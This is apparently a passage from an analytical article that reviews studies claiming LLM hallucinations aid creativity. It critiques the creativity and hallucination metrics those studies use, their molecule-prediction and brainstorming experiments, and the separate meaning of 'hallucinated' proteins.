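If 95% of a story's word pairs, 98% of its triples and 99% of its quadruples are unique, its diversity score is the product of the three, about 0.92. A list of random words would score close to 1, while a folk tale with a refrain would score lower because of the repetition. The programming score is the share of techniques in a solution that do not appear in about 30 human solutions. The solution doesn't have to work, so adding a useless but unusual technique would raise the score.

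Expert writers' judgements also give reason to doubt counts of word sequences as a measure of creativity. *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) collected 8,618 annotations from expert writers and compared them with how many of a text's word sequences were new. The experts were more likely to judge an expression creative if it had more new sequences, but about 91% of the expressions in the top quarter by this measure were not judged creative. The 91% figure doesn't apply directly to Banerjee and colleagues' diversity score, which measures repetition within one story rather than comparing a text with other texts. But neither measure accounts for whether an unusual phrase makes sense.

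Many creativity tests use *semantic distance*, a computed estimate of how much two words or sentences differ in meaning. In the Divergent Association Task, a person or model names ten nouns that are as unrelated as possible. Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026), in *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, found that a simple program that does nothing but pick distant words scores 94.1, compared with averages of 78.4 for people and 81.1 for language models. The best-scoring language model, GPT-5.4, was good at varying the words within a list but not at making its lists differ from each other, and it included "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists.

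The Divergent Association Task was still the best predictor of creative writing among the tests that Schapiro and colleagues compared, but none of the tests predicted how varied a model's answers to open-ended questions would be. The difference matters because a novelist wants one original plot, while a brainstorming team that asks the same question 20 times wants 20 different answers.

Glazer and colleagues used the Divergent Association Task and a test that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects to check whether steering worked outside fiction. Steering towards creativity raised Llama's score for unusual uses from 19.3 to 28.6 but barely changed its Divergent Association score, which went from 74.7 to 74.4. In Qwen, the Divergent Association score rose from 68.1 to 73.7, while the score for unusual uses rose only from 10.1 to 10.5. A researcher using only one of these tests might conclude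 that steering had a large effect in one model and almost none in the other.

*Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* (2025) also found that four other automatic measures agreed little with each other or across creative writing, problem-solving and research ideas. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) reported a more favourable result. Its score, based on distance from a model's training data, agreed with a human labeller on 83% of 149 pairs of answers. However, the study used only one labeller, and the same two models wrote every pair, so the labeller may partly have been responding to a consistent difference in style.

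*Beyond Divergent Creativity* (2026) proposes a partial remedy. It asks models for words that differ from each other but relate to a cue word, and excludes models whose words do not fit the cue well enough. Random words then serve as an example of high novelty rather than as a winning answer. In an equivalent check for stories, people would judge whether each twist makes sense before it counts as creative.

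The measure of hallucination is also flawed, because it can count true answers as hallucinations. Glazer and colleagues counted a trivia answer as a hallucination if it did not exactly match an accepted answer, after standard adjustments such as for punctuation. One question asks what hobble, pencil and dirndl are types of. Qwen answered "clothing", which is true but less specific than the expected "skirt", and the change to "skirt" after ablation counted as a factual correction. When asked in which decade the New Model Army began, Qwen first answered "1645", giving the correct year instead of the decade.

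Other corrections fixed factual errors. For example, Qwen originally named Italy as the host of the 2006 football World Cup, but ablating any one of three components changed its answer to Germany. Average answer length hardly changed, so shorter answers don't explain the gains, but some gains may come from answers that fit the expected form better. *HalluLens* separates hallucination from factuality, and exact matching therefore adds a third factor, the ability to phrase an answer as the test expects.

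### Are hallucinated replies better stories?

The experiments so far don't test whether false content is useful. Sui and colleagues, who defend hallucination as a form of storytelling, looked for measurable qualities that might make it valuable. They trained a classifier on Reddit posts to distinguish stories from other text, and measured a text's *narrativity* by the classifier's estimated probability that it is a story. They then compared hallucinated and truthful replies in three collections of conversations.

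| Collection | Hallucinated replies | Truthful replies | Who wrote the hallucinated replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | 0.620 | 0.518 | People |
| BEGIN | 0.658 | 0.561 | People and older models |
| HaluEval | 0.655 | 0.638 | ChatGPT |

Hallucinated replies were more story-like in all three collections, but the gap was smallest in the only one where ChatGPT wrote them. That gap was 0.017, about a tenth of the typical spread between replies, and researchers had asked ChatGPT to hallucinate. The larger gap in FaithDial reflects how people write when they go beyond their source, so it is weak evidence about language models.

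The comparison also confounds whether a reply is false with how much it says. In FaithDial, the truthful category includes generic and uncooperative replies, which contain few invented facts because they contain little information. A vague "I'm not sure about that" will read less like a story than an invented anecdote. Researchers could separate the two effects by comparing each invented anecdote with a true one of similar length and detail.

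Sui and colleagues also found that more story-like replies were more coherent, but how story-like a reply was accounted for almost none of the differences in coherence (pseudo-R² = 0.004). With 65,287 replies, even a relationship this small can be statistically significant. Sui and colleagues don't claim that people benefit from hallucinated replies, and they propose experiments with human participants to test this.

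### False descriptions of molecules

Yuan, Qu and colleagues (2025) ran a more direct test in drug discovery. In *Can Hallucinations Help?*, they asked seven language models yes/no questions about molecules, such as whether a molecule can enter the brain from the blood. Each question included the molecule's structure, written as a string of characters. Some conditions added an often inaccurate description written by a language model, and others added accurate facts from PubChem, a public chemistry database.

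The table shows the average AUROC over five sets of molecules, where 0.50 is the score for guessing. The last column gives the best result from three sources of hallucinated descriptions.

| Model answering | Structure only | With PubChem facts | With hallucinated description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.42 | 0.64 | 0.58 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
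| Falcon3-Mamba-7B | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| ChemLLM-7B | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4o | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

Six of the seven models did better with hallucinated descriptions than with the structure alone. But all the models except Falcon3-Mamba did better with accurate facts from PubChem than with hallucinated descriptions, although PubChem covered only 88% of the molecules. With hallucinated descriptions, Falcon3-Mamba did only slightly better than guessing, and with the structure alone or PubChem facts it did worse than guessing.

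Llama-3.1-8B's large improvement is less impressive because its starting AUROC of 0.42 means that it tended to rank the molecules in the wrong order. Reversing its answers would raise the score to 0.58, as high as with the hallucinated descriptions. The descriptions may have helped the model understand the question or use "yes" and "no" consistently, without telling it anything useful about chemistry.

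Yuan and colleagues also collected 18,872 descriptions that led Falcon3-Mamba to a correct answer with more confidence than any of the comparison inputs did. Another model classified 85% of these helpful hallucinations as incorrect statements about a molecule's structure. Yuan and colleagues suggest that such errors act like "what if" scenarios that improve the model's judgement. But they don't report how common the same errors were in unhelpful descriptions, and if they were equally common there, they wouldn't explain why some descriptions helped.

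One of the paper's experiments counts against the idea that false content caused the improvement. At higher temperatures, the descriptions matched the reference text less closely, but the scores changed by less than three points and followed no steady trend. The reference text also came from a language model, MolT5, trained to describe molecules, so a low match with it doesn't establish exactly how much of a description is false. The main experiments didn't test unrelated text of the same length, or descriptions with only the errors corrected, so the improvement could come from the true parts of a description or from having more text in the prompt.

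### Falsehood and variety in idea generation

Studies of brainstorming face a similar problem, because the label "hallucination" can cover ideas that aren't false. In *Heaven-Sent or Hell-Bent?*, Yang, Yuan and colleagues (2025) gave six models 100 open-ended research tasks in ten fields and collected 6,000 responses. They divided hallucinations into "defective" ones, which contain errors or violate scientific principles, and "intelligent" ones. A response counts as an intelligent hallucination if it scores at least 4 out of 5 for both originality and value, and at least 3 for feasibility.

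Those scores don't require a response to be false, so an accurate and original research proposal would qualify as an intelligent hallucination. Yang and colleagues found that models could produce fewer defective hallucinations without becoming less innovative. This is evidence that good ideas don't require scientific errors. It doesn't show that false statements are valuable, because the responses the researchers valued may have been sound.

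Their overall score gives a weight of 0.6 to the share of intelligent hallucinations and 0.4 to the share of responses that are neither intelligent nor defective. A model that produces only dull, correct responses therefore scores 0.4, while one that produces half intelligent and half defective responses scores 0.3, even though a chemist who can quickly discard the bad suggestions might much prefer the second model.

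Trials with people usually compare work done with and without AI help. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), writers completed metaphors for situations such as the most boring class they had ever taken. Some worked alone, some could use or change AI suggestions, and others wrote a metaphor first and then refined it with AI. A metaphor such as "it feels like watching paint dry" is not a factual claim, so a difference between these groups couldn't show whether hallucination helps creativity.

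Research on product and design ideas has the same gap. In the trials listed by *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a systematic review, people rated novelty or creativity, not whether the AI's suggestions were true. These trials include one with 1,701 lay participants and one with 49 academics who worked on research ideas. *Leveraging LLMs for Design Ideation* (2025) tested a tool that offers designers analogies and unexpected leads. Ideas developed with the tool got higher ratings, but the paper calls for further comparison of ideas with and without AI help before drawing conclusions about the AI's contribution. An unexpected analogy can also be accurate. For example, a correct description of a termite mound might give a designer a good idea for a ventilation system.

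*A Review of LLM-Assisted Ideation* (2025) found that researchers mostly control the novelty of a model's ideas through settings such as temperature. A higher temperature can increase both variety and error, which makes the two hard to separate. In four of the 61 studies it reviewed, the model's ideas served mainly to stimulate people's own thinking. False ideas might stimulate thinking as well as true ones, but falsehood itself would be an advantage only if they did so better.

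To separate the effect of false claims from the effect of unusual suggestions, researchers could give two groups of chemists the same unusual compounds, attaching invented experimental results for one group and an "untested" label for the other. If the first group found more compounds that worked, the false results would have helped, perhaps by encouraging people to pursue ideas they would otherwise have dismissed. If the groups did equally well, any benefit would come from the suggestions alone. The researchers would also need to count the experiments each group wasted and tell the participants the truth afterwards.

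### "Hallucinated" proteins

Defenders of hallucination often cite protein design, where the word has a different meaning. Sui and colleagues, for example, cite "De novo protein design by deep network hallucination", a 2021 *Nature* paper by Ivan Anishchenko and colleagues. Yang and colleagues attribute such proteins to language models, but Anishchenko's team used a neural network that predicts a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence.

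The team started with random sequences, for which the network predicted only a blurry structure. A program then made small changes to each sequence and favoured those that made the predicted structure sharper. After many changes, the network predicted a well-defined structure for a sequence that did not come from nature. This sense of "hallucination" is closer to the word's older use in image research.

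Each of these sequences was a proposal the team could test rather than a false claim about an existing protein. The team made 129 of them in bacteria, and 27 formed stable proteins with properties that matched the designs. They determined the detailed structures of three, and all three were close to the network's predictions.
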